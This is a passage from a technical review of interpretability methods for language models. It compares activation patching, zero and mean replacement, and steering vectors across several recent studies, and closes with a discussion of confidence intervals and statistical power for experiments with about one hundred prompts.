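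For each attention block or MLP, Guo and colleagues replace the output at the final token, once with its value from another prompt and once with zeros. If $Y$ is the original logit difference, the two scores and their contrast are

$$S_{\text{swap}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(Y - Y_{\text{swap}})^2]}{2\,\text{Var}(Y)}, \qquad S_{\text{zero}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(Y - Y_{\text{zero}})^2]}{2\,\text{Var}(Y)}, \qquad \delta = S_{\text{swap}} - S_{\text{zero}}$$

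The additive model shows what $\delta$ measures. If a component's amount has mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$, and the other prompt is drawn independently, then

$$\delta = \frac{b_i^2\,(\sigma_i^2 - \mu_i^2)}{2\,\text{Var}(Y)}$$

The contrast is positive if the varying part of the contribution is larger than the constant part. In the worked example, $\sigma^2 - \mu^2$ is $2.25 - 0.25 = 2$ for the two components that distinguish A from B, and $0 - 25 = -25$ for the constant component. Guo and colleagues prove a version of this result with bounds on the error, though nobody can measure those bounds on a real model.

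Guo and colleagues tested the method on factual recall in GPT-2 small, using 500 pairs of prompts. The first-layer MLP had the highest swap score of the 24 attention blocks and MLPs, at 0.181, with a contrast of +0.103. Standard importance scores had ranked it between 9th and 13th. To find out what information it carried, they varied which part of the fact the two prompts shared. Its swap score was 0.214 when the subjects and relations both differed. The score fell to 0.081 when both prompts asked about the same relation, such as who owns something, but only to 0.172 when they shared the subject. The tenth layer's attention showed the opposite pattern, with its score falling from 0.067 to 0.014 when the prompts shared the subject.

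So at the final token, the first-layer MLP mostly carries the type of fact requested, and the later attention block carries its subject. This makes sense because a first-layer MLP receives little information beyond the token at its own position. In one example, Guo and colleagues patched from a prompt ending in "can be found in" into one ending in "is owned by". If every prompt used the same template, as in the Eiffel Tower example, this MLP would probably have a much smaller swap score.

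The role of the first-layer MLP also depends on the task. On the indirect-object task, its contrast was negative, and the strongest positive contrasts were in late attention blocks.

The evidence for the two roles is weaker than these results suggest. In an appendix, the first-layer MLP also ranks first under zero and mean replacement when the score is the squared change. The jump from 9th place to 1st is therefore probably due more to squaring, which keeps positive and negative effects from cancelling out, than to patching. Replacing the MLP's output with Gaussian noise gave a score of 0.101, over half the swap score, so part of the effect comes from disruption rather than the other prompt's content.

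Guo and colleagues also checked the contrast using means instead of zeros, and it was still positive (+0.067). But a positive result was almost guaranteed, because in an additive model the swap score is always twice the mean-replacement score, which makes this contrast positive for any component whose output varies.

The results for Qwen2.5-1.5B are harder to fit into the two roles. The first-layer attention block had the largest swap score, but its contrast was strongly negative, so by the method's rule it isn't mainly a content carrier. The first-layer MLP's swap score was 5.37 times its zero score. The ratio can't exceed 2 in an additive model, so the additive explanation doesn't hold there.

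### When the contributions don't simply add up

Real transformers depart from the additive model in two main ways. Normalisation scales each component's output by a factor that depends on what all the other components have added to the residual stream. Later layers also change their outputs when an earlier component's output changes, as in self-repair.

Khemais worked out the error exactly for a head followed by the MLP of the same layer. Let $r$ be the residual stream after the attention block, $\eta$ the part of it that the experimenter removes from the head's output, and $g$ the combined effect of normalisation and the MLP. The additive model assumes that the MLP's output stays at $g(r)$, but it actually becomes $g(r - \eta)$. The interaction term is the difference:

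$$g(r - \eta) - g(r) = -Dg(r)\,\eta - R, \qquad \lVert R \rVert \le \Lambda\,\lVert \eta \rVert^2$$

$Dg(r)$ is the derivative of $g$ at $r$, and $\Lambda$ bounds the curvature of $g$. Removing half as much of the head's output halves the leading term and cuts the bound on the remainder to a quarter. If the experimenter removes only the MLP, this term is zero because nothing else in that layer comes after it, though the outputs of later layers can still change.

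Adding a product to the worked example shows what an interaction can do to the results:

$$s = a_1 + a_2 + k\,a_1 a_2$$

The weight on the first component is now $1 + k\,a_2$ instead of 1.

| $k$ | Prompt A | Prompt B | Either prompt, one component patched from the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | +2 | −2.5 | +2 |
| 0 | +4 | −2 | +1 |
| 1 | +8 | −1 | −1 |

With $k = -0.5$, patching one component from A into B restores the full result, while patching it from B into A has no effect. This is the OR case; $k = 1$ gives the AND case. The same two components can therefore act as an OR or an AND, depending on how the rest of the network combines them.

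The interaction also affects the other methods. With $k = -0.5$, the weight on the first component is $1 - 0.5 \times 2 = 0$ on prompt A, so zero replacement, mean replacement and steering along that component's direction have no effect on that prompt. They still work on prompt B, so the effect of steering now depends on the prompt.

The methods move an activation by different amounts, so they produce interactions of different sizes. In a 2026 analysis cited by Khemais, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the interaction in activation patching grows with the distance between the original and the patched activation. Zero replacement can move an activation much further than mean replacement, so the two may disagree more than the additive formulas predict.

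Khemais tested how well the additive model predicts the answers of five trained networks after 39 different removals. The larger the interaction, the less often the prediction was right (a rank correlation of −0.83). This isn't very surprising, since Khemais measured the interaction as the gap between the predicted and the actual readout. In the first 14 removals, a clear gap in interaction size separated good predictions from bad ones. The gap disappeared when Khemais added the other 25, so there is no known size below which a researcher can safely ignore interactions.

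### The subspace illusion

Patching only part of an activation can create another kind of disagreement, in which the part has an effect but the whole does not. Researchers often patch along a single direction because the information they are looking for may occupy only a small part of a component's output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can mislead, using a network with three hidden units:

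$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

The first unit varies with the input, but the output doesn't depend on it, so Makelov and colleagues call it disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so they call it dormant. Only the third carries the input to the output. The table shows what happens when the experimenter runs the network on an input of 1 and patches in values from an input of 5.

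| What the experimenter patches | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Unit 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Units 1 and 2 together | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The diagonal direction between units 1 and 2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching along the diagonal gives the same output as patching the unit that actually carries the input. The two inputs differ along the diagonal only because of the disconnected unit, but adding that difference along the diagonal also changes the dormant unit, which changes the output.

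Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it produces a chosen answer. They trained the direction in the hidden layer of an MLP that earlier work had found unimportant for the task. Patching along it reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, while patching the whole hidden layer increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights map to zero, the reduction shrank to 13.5%.

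A direction trained in the residual stream passed the same test. It reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, and by 127.5% with the part that doesn't affect the main answer-copying heads removed. Makelov and colleagues recommend the residual stream for this kind of search because everything a layer adds at a position has to go through it.

### Is it really an illusion?

Wu and colleagues disputed the term "illusion" in a 2024 reply. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) quotes them as saying they would see well-supported cases as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". On this view, the experiment has found a real pathway, even if the model doesn't normally use it.

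Makelov and colleagues had raised a related objection themselves. The three-unit network has two diagonals between units 1 and 2. In the example above, patching along one raises the output by 4, and along the other lowers it by 4. One could therefore say that both diagonals carry the input and normally cancel out, instead of calling one unit disconnected and the other dormant. The two descriptions are mathematically equivalent.

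Makelov and colleagues still think cancellation is the less likely explanation in a trained model. They found misleading directions even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so finding such a direction is little evidence of what the MLP has learned. They also expect one in nearly every MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream, and it would be surprising if all of those MLPs took part in the task. I find this a convincing reason not to locate a behaviour in an MLP based on a trained direction, but it doesn't rule out cancellation in any particular case.

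Tanyel and Ayvaz avoid the argument over the word by comparing every trained direction with a patch of the whole state at the same site. They proved that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts move the output in the opposite direction, as the second diagonal does.

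Patching along a trained direction can move the output further than the whole patch does, and how much further depends largely on what the direction is trained to do. On a movie-review task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained a direction in the last layer to make the other answer as probable as possible. Patching along it moved the output three times as far as replacing the entire input. Across fourteen models, most of the excess disappeared when they instead trained directions to match the effect of the whole patch.

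Tanyel and Ayvaz found the excess in the residual stream, which also qualifies the advice to use that stream. Even patching the direction that Makelov and colleagues considered faithful had a larger effect than patching the whole residual stream at that position (140.7% against 123.6%).

### What the illusion implies for steering

Steering can activate a dormant pathway even more easily than patching can. Patching along a direction has no effect unless the two prompts differ in that direction, but steering adds the difference directly. In the three-unit network, adding 2 to the dormant unit raises the output by 4, even though that unit is zero on every input. A peak in steering's effect may therefore mark a pathway the model never uses.

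The risk depends on how the researcher built the vector. A difference-of-means vector contains only directions in which the two sets of activations differ on average. For inputs of 5 and 1 in the three-unit network, the vector is (4, 0, 4), so adding it does not change the dormant unit. Adding it to the activations for an input of 1 gives an output of 5, the same as patching all three units. A vector trained to produce a behaviour can also contain directions in which the two sets do not differ.

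Tanyel and Ayvaz proved a similar result for patching. If all pairs change the activation along one direction and the prompt's class determines its answer, patching along the difference of means has the same effect as patching the whole state, again for small changes. They didn't test steering, so the excess they measured may be a different size for steering.

A direction can be active on some prompts and inactive on others. A steering vector built from multiple-choice questions may point along a direction that never varies in ordinary conversation, so adding it to a conversation could open a pathway that the model doesn't use there. Building the vector from the same kind of prompts as the behaviour under study reduces this risk. If patching the whole residual stream at the same layer and positions has no effect but steering does, the vector is probably acting through a pathway that the model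 doesn't use on those prompts.

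## What happens when the methods are applied to the same behaviour?

Few studies have applied more than one of these methods to the same behaviour. Most compare patching with steering and leave out removal, and several use only models above 9 billion parameters. Some test both methods across the same layers. Others use patching to choose a layer and then steer only there. This can show that steering works at that layer, but not that it works better there than at other layers.

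### Rhyming couplets

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) asked where a model keeps the rhyme it has to produce. After a first line ending in "fright", the second line should end in a word such as "night". The model could look up the rhyme at "fright" while it writes the second line, or first copy the rhyme to the newline token between the two lines.

Ma and Rui ran the models on a version of the first line ending in "fear" and saved the residual stream at the last word and at the newline. They copied one of these two activations into the "fright" run and counted how often the second line then rhymed with "fear". They used five prompt pairs, with 20 sampled completions each, in 14 models of 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. For the smaller models, the table gives the share of completions with the new rhyme when they patched every layer at once.

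| Model | Last word patched | Newline patched |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15% | 2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42% | 7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53% | 2% |
| Gemma-3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 78% | 0% |
| Llama-3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama-3 3B | 87% | 0% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |

Patching the last word often changed the rhyme, which is unsurprising because the two prompts differ in that word. But even patching every layer at the newline almost never gave the second line the new rhyme, so these models apparently don't pass the rhyme through the newline.

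The low rates in the smallest Qwen models are harder to interpret. A model that seldom rhymes can't be redirected towards another rhyme, so the 1% for Qwen3-0.6B may reflect how badly it rhymes rather than where the rhyme is stored. All the rates are rough estimates, because 100 completions from five prompt pairs aren't independent observations.

Ma and Rui repeated the experiment with steering in the largest model of each family: Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. They averaged the residual stream over 100 prompts for each of ten rhymes, subtracted one rhyme's average from another's, and added 1.5 times the difference at a single layer and position. Steering gave the same layer-by-layer pattern as patching. In Gemma-3-27B, both methods largely stopped working at the last word around layer 30 and started working at the newline. At the newline, patching peaked at 63% at layer 33, and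 steering reached 85 to 95% across layers 30 to 40. In the other two models, both methods worked at the last word and had almost no effect at the newline.

This is the clearest agreement between patching and steering in any of these studies, and the additive model predicts it when the steering vector is close to the natural difference between prompts. Ma and Rui estimate that steering needed 10 to 100 times as much data as patching, since building the vectors alone took 1,000 runs. They didn't steer any of the small models, so the agreement covers only models of 27 billion parameters and above.

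In Gemma-3-27B, patching attention heads one at a time at the newline had no measurable effect, and neither did patching the three heads that attended most strongly to the last word. Patching the top five together produced the new rhyme in 46% of completions, so a sweep of single heads would have missed the transfer.

Ma and Rui also replaced the last word's state with zeros, but only as a control. The new rhyme almost never appeared. They didn't count how often the old rhyme disappeared, so the experiment doesn't test what removing that state does to the original rhyme.

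### Good and bad news in models of 1 to 3 billion parameters

Venkatesh (2026), in *Negative Before Positive*, used patching and steering in three much smaller instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B. Each condition had 100 prompt pairs. Each neutral message had a good-news version and a bad-news version. For example, a message about receiving an email from a PhD programme had one version about being accepted and another about being rejected. The measure was the average log probability of replies starting with words such as "congratulations", minus the average for words such as "sorry" and "noted".

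Copying activations from the good-news version into the neutral one typically had its largest effect at 53 to 66% of the models' depth, compared with 14 to 27% for the bad-news version. Venkatesh then built a difference-of-means vector at the median peak layer for each condition, scaled it to length 1, and added it to 50 unrelated neutral prompts.

Adding the good-news vector with a coefficient of 10 moved the score in the positive direction on all prompts in the two smaller models and on 92% of prompts in Qwen2.5-3B. Subtracting it moved the score in the negative direction on 70 to 84% of prompts. The bad-news vector had the opposite of its intended effect in Llama and only a weak effect in the Qwen models.

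A likely reason for the failure is that the steering used a different token position from the one where patching had found the effect. Venkatesh's heatmaps of layers and positions show the patching effects concentrated around the phrase that gives the outcome, such as "got rejected". But Venkatesh took the steering vectors from the final token and added them there too. At 14 to 27% of the depth, the final token may have received little information about the outcome, in which case the vectors would contain mostly unrelated differences between the prompts.

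The good-news result is also weaker evidence for the patching peak than it appears, because Venkatesh didn't steer at other layers. In Raj's sweeps of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, steering worked best at 35 to 70% of the depth, so a layer near the middle might have worked here regardless of where patching peaked.

Some patches may also be misaligned, because the neutral and emotional prompts in each pair differ in more than one word and sometimes in length. Venkatesh padded the shorter prompt on the left, which lines up the ends of the two prompts but not always the earlier positions.

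### Large steering vectors can work where patching fails

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) found a much sharper disagreement in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The task was to change verbs from the present to the past tense for Qwen, and to translate English words into Spanish for Llama. Each prompt contained ten worked examples followed by a new word. The examples had the right answers in the correct version of the prompt, while the shuffled version paired the same answers with the wrong words.

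All the interventions changed the residual stream at the final token of the shuffled prompt. The steering vector was a function vector, here the average output of one or a few attention heads over 45 correct prompts. Shih and colleagues chose the layer and coefficient that steered well on separate prompts, then tested them on 64 new prompts per model.

Each effect is a share of the gain from patching the final token at the chosen layer and all later layers. This reference patch was bound to succeed because it includes the last layer. The table gives the effects of intervening once, at layer 7 in Qwen and layer 8 in Llama.

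| Intervention at one layer | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Patching from the correct prompt | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Steering vector at natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Steering vector at full size | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Natural difference enlarged to full size | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Other task's steering vector at full size | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random vector at full size | 0.175 | −0.316 |

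A vector of "natural size" is as long as the difference between the model's own activations on the correct and the shuffled prompt. The full-size vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. At natural size, steering and patching both indicated that this site had almost no influence on the answer, and only the full-size vectors steered the answer.

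The patch may have failed because the final token hadn't yet received the necessary information from the examples. Patching a correct value into that token at one early layer wouldn't prevent later layers from reading the shuffled examples directly.

The controls suggest that the large vectors worked differently in the two models. In Qwen, a vector for a different task had at least as large an effect as the right one, which means that much of the effect came from adding a large vector in any of several meaningful directions. Llama responded only to the function vector. But enlarging the natural difference between Llama's activations on the two prompts had no positive effect, so the function vector doesn't seem to reproduce the change that correct examples normally make at that site.

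Shih and colleagues also added the steering vector at one layer and subtracted it at a later one. In all 14 cases they tested, this removed the task-specific effect unless the subtraction came late in the network, from layers 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama. Later layers therefore still depended on the vector itself, rather than on a lasting representation of the task that the early layers had made from it.

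These results come from one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there. They show that a large disagreement is possible in small models, but not how common it is.

### Comparing the methods layer by layer

*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) reports a similar disagreement across layers in four open-weights models. The patch copied activations from a run on a question with added context about time into a run on the question alone, and the measure was how often the answer flipped. The steering vector was the average difference between activations with and without the added context, taken over a separate set of training questions.

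Across the layers where both results were available, the rank correlations between patching and steering success were −0.67, −0.82, −0.98 and 0.0. Steering worked well at early layers where patching flipped almost no answers. In three of the models, the layer where patching peaked would therefore probably have been a poor place to steer. In most of the models, steering success rose with the coherence of the shift, which presumably means how similar the activation difference was from one question to the next. An average vector should work best when the individual differences agree.

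In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) reports the opposite result, that the layers where patching had the most effect overlapped substantially with the best layers for steering. The study covers the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B on 12 tasks, such as finding antonyms or capital cities. Each steering vector was the difference between the average activation on 15 prompts with worked examples and the average on 15 without. Nadaf gives the overlapping layers as 12 to 18 in base Llama, 24 to 32 in instruction-tuned Llama, 22 to 36 in Gemma and 14 to 22 in Mistral.

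I don't think this is strong evidence of agreement, for two reasons. First, the best steering layers in Nadaf's own layer profiles are often earlier. For capital cities, they averaged layer 6.5 in base Llama and 5.2 in instruction-tuned Llama, far from the patching peaks. For antonyms in base Llama, the average was closer, at layer 11.

The second reason is that Nadaf patched between two steered runs, one using the steering vector from the matching prompt template and the other using a vector from a different template. This traces how the effect of steering travels through the network, rather than where the model normally performs the task. If both runs have the same prompt, they are identical until the vector enters, so patching any earlier layer can't change the answer. Some overlap with the steering layers is therefore built into the experiment.

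The patches also recovered relatively little, with means between 0.10 and 0.30 across cases and layers. Some easy tasks, such as forming plurals, reached a recovery of 1 at particular layers. Tasks where steering had worked poorly, such as spelling a word backwards, had no recovery at any layer in five of the six models.

### Removal, patching and steering on sign errors

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) used all three kinds of intervention at the same late layers. Its five models had 14 to 72 billion parameters, so none is small in the sense used here.

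The behaviour was writing a plus or a minus sign at one point in a long calculation, either a 4×4 determinant or an integral solved by parts. A wrong sign gives a wrong final answer even if the rest of the arithmetic is right. Agarwal and colleagues replayed each model's own solution up to that sign and measured the written sign's lead, which is its logit minus the logit of the other sign.

They first located the sign without intervening. At every layer, they used the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to the residual stream, to see which sign the stream favoured. Depending on the model and task, the lead peaked in the last quarter of the network in 70 to 100% of the errors with a clear final lead. A late peak isn't surprising with this measure, because the stream has to take the form of an answer by the last layer. Agarwal and colleagues then used the MLPs' direct contributions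 to the lead to choose a few layers in each model.

Removing the sign direction from any one of these layers had little effect, except at Llama's final layers. The table compares removing it from five layers at once with steering. For steering, Agarwal and colleagues subtracted a direction for "minus" and counted how many wrongly written minus signs became plus signs at the highest steering strength.

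| Model | Removing five layers together | Steering, determinants | Steering, integrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (14B) | Almost no effect | 3% | 4% |
| Mistral-Small (24B) | Almost no effect | 34% | 76% |
| Gemma-3 (27B) | Large effect in the first batch of cases | 39% | 54% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | Lead fell by 4.25 logits on determinants and 7.09 on integrals | 35% | 81% |
| Qwen-2.5 (72B) | Lead fell by 2.52 logits on determinants | 28% | 37% |

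A random direction of the same size flipped only one of 923 signs. The range for steering success, 4% to 93%, comes from a second batch of cases that Agarwal and colleagues had set aside for testing. The 93% is 13 of 14 integrals in Llama, so the top of the range is uncertain, but the gap between Phi-4 and the other models is still large.

Removal and steering disagreed most clearly in Mistral, where removing the layers had almost no effect but steering at them often flipped the sign. In Llama, both had large effects. The steering direction wasn't specific to errors, since in Llama the same subtraction also broke 131 of 138 determinants in which the minus was correct.

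The patching experiment replaced the activation just before the sign with an average activation from other runs. Averages from correct solutions corrected almost none of the errors. Averages from wrong solutions made 79 of 107 correct solutions wrong in Mistral at the highest strength, but none of 130 in Llama, where steering had worked well.

The methods may disagree partly because they used different contrasts. Steering moved the activation along a direction that separates minus from plus, whereas the patch compared correct solutions with wrong ones. Many correct solutions also contain a minus at that point, and Agarwal and colleagues found that the two kinds of solution carried much the same signal at some of the key layers. Patching from a solution with a plus into one with a minus would be a fairer comparison with steering.

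### Why did Phi-4 resist?

In Phi-4, all three interventions had little effect on the written sign. Their results agreed with each other but not with those of the logit lens, which had located the sign at least as clearly in Phi-4 as in the other models. Agarwal and colleagues give two main explanations, redundancy and large margins.

About 15 late MLP layers in Phi-4 contribute redundantly to the sign. Intervening on a few of them leaves the others in place, and later layers may compensate for the change.

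When Phi-4 got the sign of a determinant wrong, the wrong sign led the right one by a median of 17.8 logits, which makes it about 50 million times as probable. An intervention that adds 5 logits in favour of the right sign would reverse a lead of 3, but would only reduce this one to 12.8, so the model would still give the wrong sign.

The evidence for the margin explanation is fairly good. A stronger intervention, which removed the sign direction and set some attention outputs to zero, greatly lowered the lead in Phi-4 without flipping the sign. Even when Agarwal and colleagues adjusted the steering strength for each case, only about half of the signs flipped.

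Redundancy is harder to establish. When Agarwal and colleagues applied mean replacement to the 15 MLP layers with the largest contributions, the lead fell by only 1.34 logits, less than a tenth of the total. If these layers supplied most of the lead, replacing them should have reduced it much more. Other components may supply the rest, or later layers may compensate. The means may also still have favoured a minus, since 87% of Phi-4's 410 determinant cases had one at the tested point.

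Agarwal and colleagues also argue that steering works better against layers that always push towards minus than against layers that amplify whichever sign the model already favours. But Llama has the clearest amplifier of the five models and the highest success rate on integrals. Large margins look like a simpler explanation for the resistance, although one resistant model isn't much evidence for either explanation.

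### Does locating a behaviour help someone change it?

*Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026) tests whether patching or zero replacement is better for choosing which heads to steer. It covers three behaviours (refusal, sycophancy and writing in verse) in three models of 10.7 to 14 billion parameters, with 50 prompt pairs for each behaviour.

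To score a head for verse, they ran the model on a prompt asking for prose and patched in the head's output from a matching prompt asking for verse. The score was the log probability of the whole verse response minus that of the prose response. They calculated a second score the same way after setting the head's output to zero. They then steered the highest-scoring heads, trying 12 shares of the heads and 10 steering strengths. A steered response counted as a success only if a judge model gave it top marks for the behaviour, relevance and fluency.

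The table shows success rates averaged over the nine combinations of model and behaviour. The overall column also includes a third steering method that learns its intervention from examples.

| How they chose the heads | Steering with a difference of means | Overwriting with a scaled mean | All three steering methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Zero replacement | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
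| Linear probe | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| At random | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

Patching was clearly the better guide to which heads to steer. With ordinary difference-of-means steering, zero replacement beat both random choice and the probe. Overall, it did no better than random choice, mostly because its heads worked badly with the other two steering methods.

Patching has an advantage here because it measures the change that steering is meant to produce. Zero replacement on the prose prompt misses heads that are active only when the prompt asks for verse, and it can give a high score to a head that supports prose but carries nothing specific to verse.

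Choosing heads carefully wasn't always necessary, however. In some models and tasks, steering all the heads at once gave equivalent control.

In an earlier study, *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that locating a fact didn't help with editing it. They studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, could recall. They located each fact with causal tracing, the version of activation patching that adds noise to the subject, using windows of five MLP layers. They then used ROME, a method that rewrites the weights of one MLP layer, to make the model give a chosen false answer.

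Across facts, the size of the tracing effect at layer 6 had a slightly negative correlation (−0.13) with how well edits at that layer worked. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. It should be positive if tracing finds where a fact can be changed. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

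The average edit success score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain. Editing weights also differs from steering, and causal tracing with noise has the problems that Zhang and Nanda described. Hase and colleagues got similar results with other ways of locating and editing facts. Tracing became somewhat more informative when they changed the editing task to match it, by making the model recall the right answer from a noisy subject. Even then, the choice of layer predicted edit success much better.

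### The closest thing to a full comparison below 9 billion parameters

None of these studies tests patching, mean replacement and steering across the same set of sites in a model below 9 billion parameters. A second experiment by Shih and colleagues comes closest. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. Part of the state was a single bit that depended on the order of the moves.

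The experiment changed the layer 12 activation at the token where the model had written the bit, but left the text unchanged. It then tested whether the model worked out the next state from the written bit or from the altered activation. It used two versions of the task, with different rules for updating the bit.

- **Steering at natural size.** Adding the average difference between the two bit values, restricted to 16 directions, made the next state follow the altered bit 80% of the time in one version and 91% in the other. Random edits of the same kind managed about 2%.
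- **Patching.** Copying in the whole activation from a single real example of the other state was about as effective, even when that example had led to a different next state.
- **Removal.** Blocking one attention connection in layer 22 removed 94% of the edit's effect in the first version. In the second, no single connection accounted for more than 24%, but blocking four together removed about 69%.
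- **Steering with a function vector.** In the first version, a larger vector built from attention heads produced the intended next state 64% of the time. Only 6 to 13% of its squared length lay in the 16 directions that Shih and colleagues had identified.

Patching and natural-size steering agreed here because the written bit was already at the edited token and later layers used it. Removal instead identified the connection that carried the bit to the next step.

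The comparison is still incomplete because Shih and colleagues applied removal to later attention connections rather than to the edited site. Their model had also learned to use the written bit through fine-tuning, and in the editing test the original model and one trained only on final answers stayed at chance.

### Where the methods agreed and where they did not

| Study | Model size (billions) | Methods compared | Result |
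|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Rui | 27–70 | Patching, steering | Agreed on position and approximate layer |
| Venkatesh | 1–3 | Patching, steering at its peak | Agreed for good news but not bad news |
| Shih and colleagues, worked examples | 7–8 | Patching, steering | Agreed at natural size but not at full size |
| Shih and colleagues, state tracking | 7 | Patching, steering, removal of connections | Patching and steering agreed; removal found a later step |
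| Nadaf | 7–9 | Patching between steered runs, steering | Reported overlap, but weak evidence |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 14–72 | Removal, patching, steering | Little effect from any in Phi-4; mixed elsewhere |
| Sankaranarayanan and colleagues | 10.7–14 | Patching or zero replacement, then steering | Patching was the better guide |
| Hase and colleagues | 6 | Causal tracing, weight editing | Essentially unrelated |

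Patching and steering agreed best when they acted on the same token position and the steering vector was close in size to the natural difference between prompts. They disagreed when the vector was much larger than that difference or when steering acted on a different position. The negative correlations in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* are harder to explain this way, because the steering vector was an average of the same differences that patching copied.

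Removal agreed least reliably with patching and steering. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), which uses zero replacement and mean patching on the same heads, notes that patching a head can change a response even when other components preserve that response after the head is removed. Mistral's sign errors show a similar gap between removal and steering. In small models, most evidence of agreement concerns patching and steering, and there is very little on how either compares with mean replacement at the same site.

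## What can about one hundred prompts per condition show?

Good matched pairs take time to write, so anyone who runs the missing comparison on a small model will probably have about one hundred prompts per condition. That is enough to measure a fairly large effect at a site chosen in advance, but often too few to rank hundreds of attention heads.

### Yes-or-no outcomes

Suppose an intervention makes the model answer "Paris" on 50 of 100 prompts. Another hundred prompts of the same kind would give a somewhat different count. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would include the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. For shares, the Wilson interval works well. With $\hat p$ as the observed share, $n$ prompts and $z = 1.96$, it is

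$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

| Successes out of 100 | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0–4% |
| 10 | 6–17% |
| 50 | 40–60% |
| 90 | 83–94% |

The more familiar formula, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, gives an interval of zero width when there are no successes, even though 100 failures don't prove that success is impossible. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using intervals of this type with fewer than a few hundred data points, and finds that bootstrap intervals also perform poorly.

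Comparing two conditions is harder, because both rates are uncertain. Power is the probability that an experiment detects a difference that really exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. For two independent sets of $n$ prompts with rates near $p$, the smallest difference detectable with that power is roughly

$$\delta \approx (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 100 prompts in each set and rates near 50%, the smallest difference the experiment can reliably detect is 20 percentage points. If the true rates were 50% and 60%, it would detect the difference only about 30% of the time, so a null result would be weak evidence that the rates are equal. When rates are near zero, it can reliably detect smaller differences, such as 5% versus 17%.

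Running both conditions on the same prompts makes a difference between them much easier to detect. The usual test, McNemar's, uses only the prompts whose answer changes and compares the number of changes in each direction. If an intervention turns ten of one hundred answers from "Rome" to "Paris" and none the other way, the p-value is 0.002. With separate sets of one hundred prompts, rates of 50% and 60% differ by the same amount but give a p-value of about 0.16.

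### Paired logit differences

Logit differences benefit even more from pairing. For each prompt, the researcher subtracts the logit difference without the intervention from the one with it. If these changes have a standard deviation of $s_d$, the smallest average change detectable with 80% power is

$$\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,s_d}{\sqrt{100}} = 0.28\,s_d$$

If the changes have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the experiment can detect an average change of 0.42 points. That is a recovery of about 0.05 on the 9-point gap between the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum runs.

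Pairing helps more when the two measurements of each prompt are more strongly correlated. If the logit difference has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across prompts in both conditions, and the conditions correlate at $\rho$, then the variance of the paired differences is $s_d^2 = 2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$. With $\sigma = 3$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the smallest change that 100 prompts per condition can detect is about 0.4 points with pairing and 1.2 with two separate sets of prompts. The separate sets would each need 1,000 prompts to match the paired design.

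### The price of a sweep

At a threshold of 0.05, one in 20 tests of sites that do nothing will give a false positive on average, so a sweep of 448 such heads would produce about 22. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. The table shows what 100 prompts can detect with 80% power after this correction, using Qwen3-1.7B as the example.

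| Sites tested | Threshold | Paired logit differences | Two independent yes-or-no rates near 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, chosen in advance | 0.05 | 0.28 standard deviations | 20 points |
| 28 layers | 0.0018 | 0.40 | 28 points |
| 196 layers and positions | 0.00026 | 0.45 | 32 points |
| 448 heads | 0.00011 | 0.47 | 33 points |

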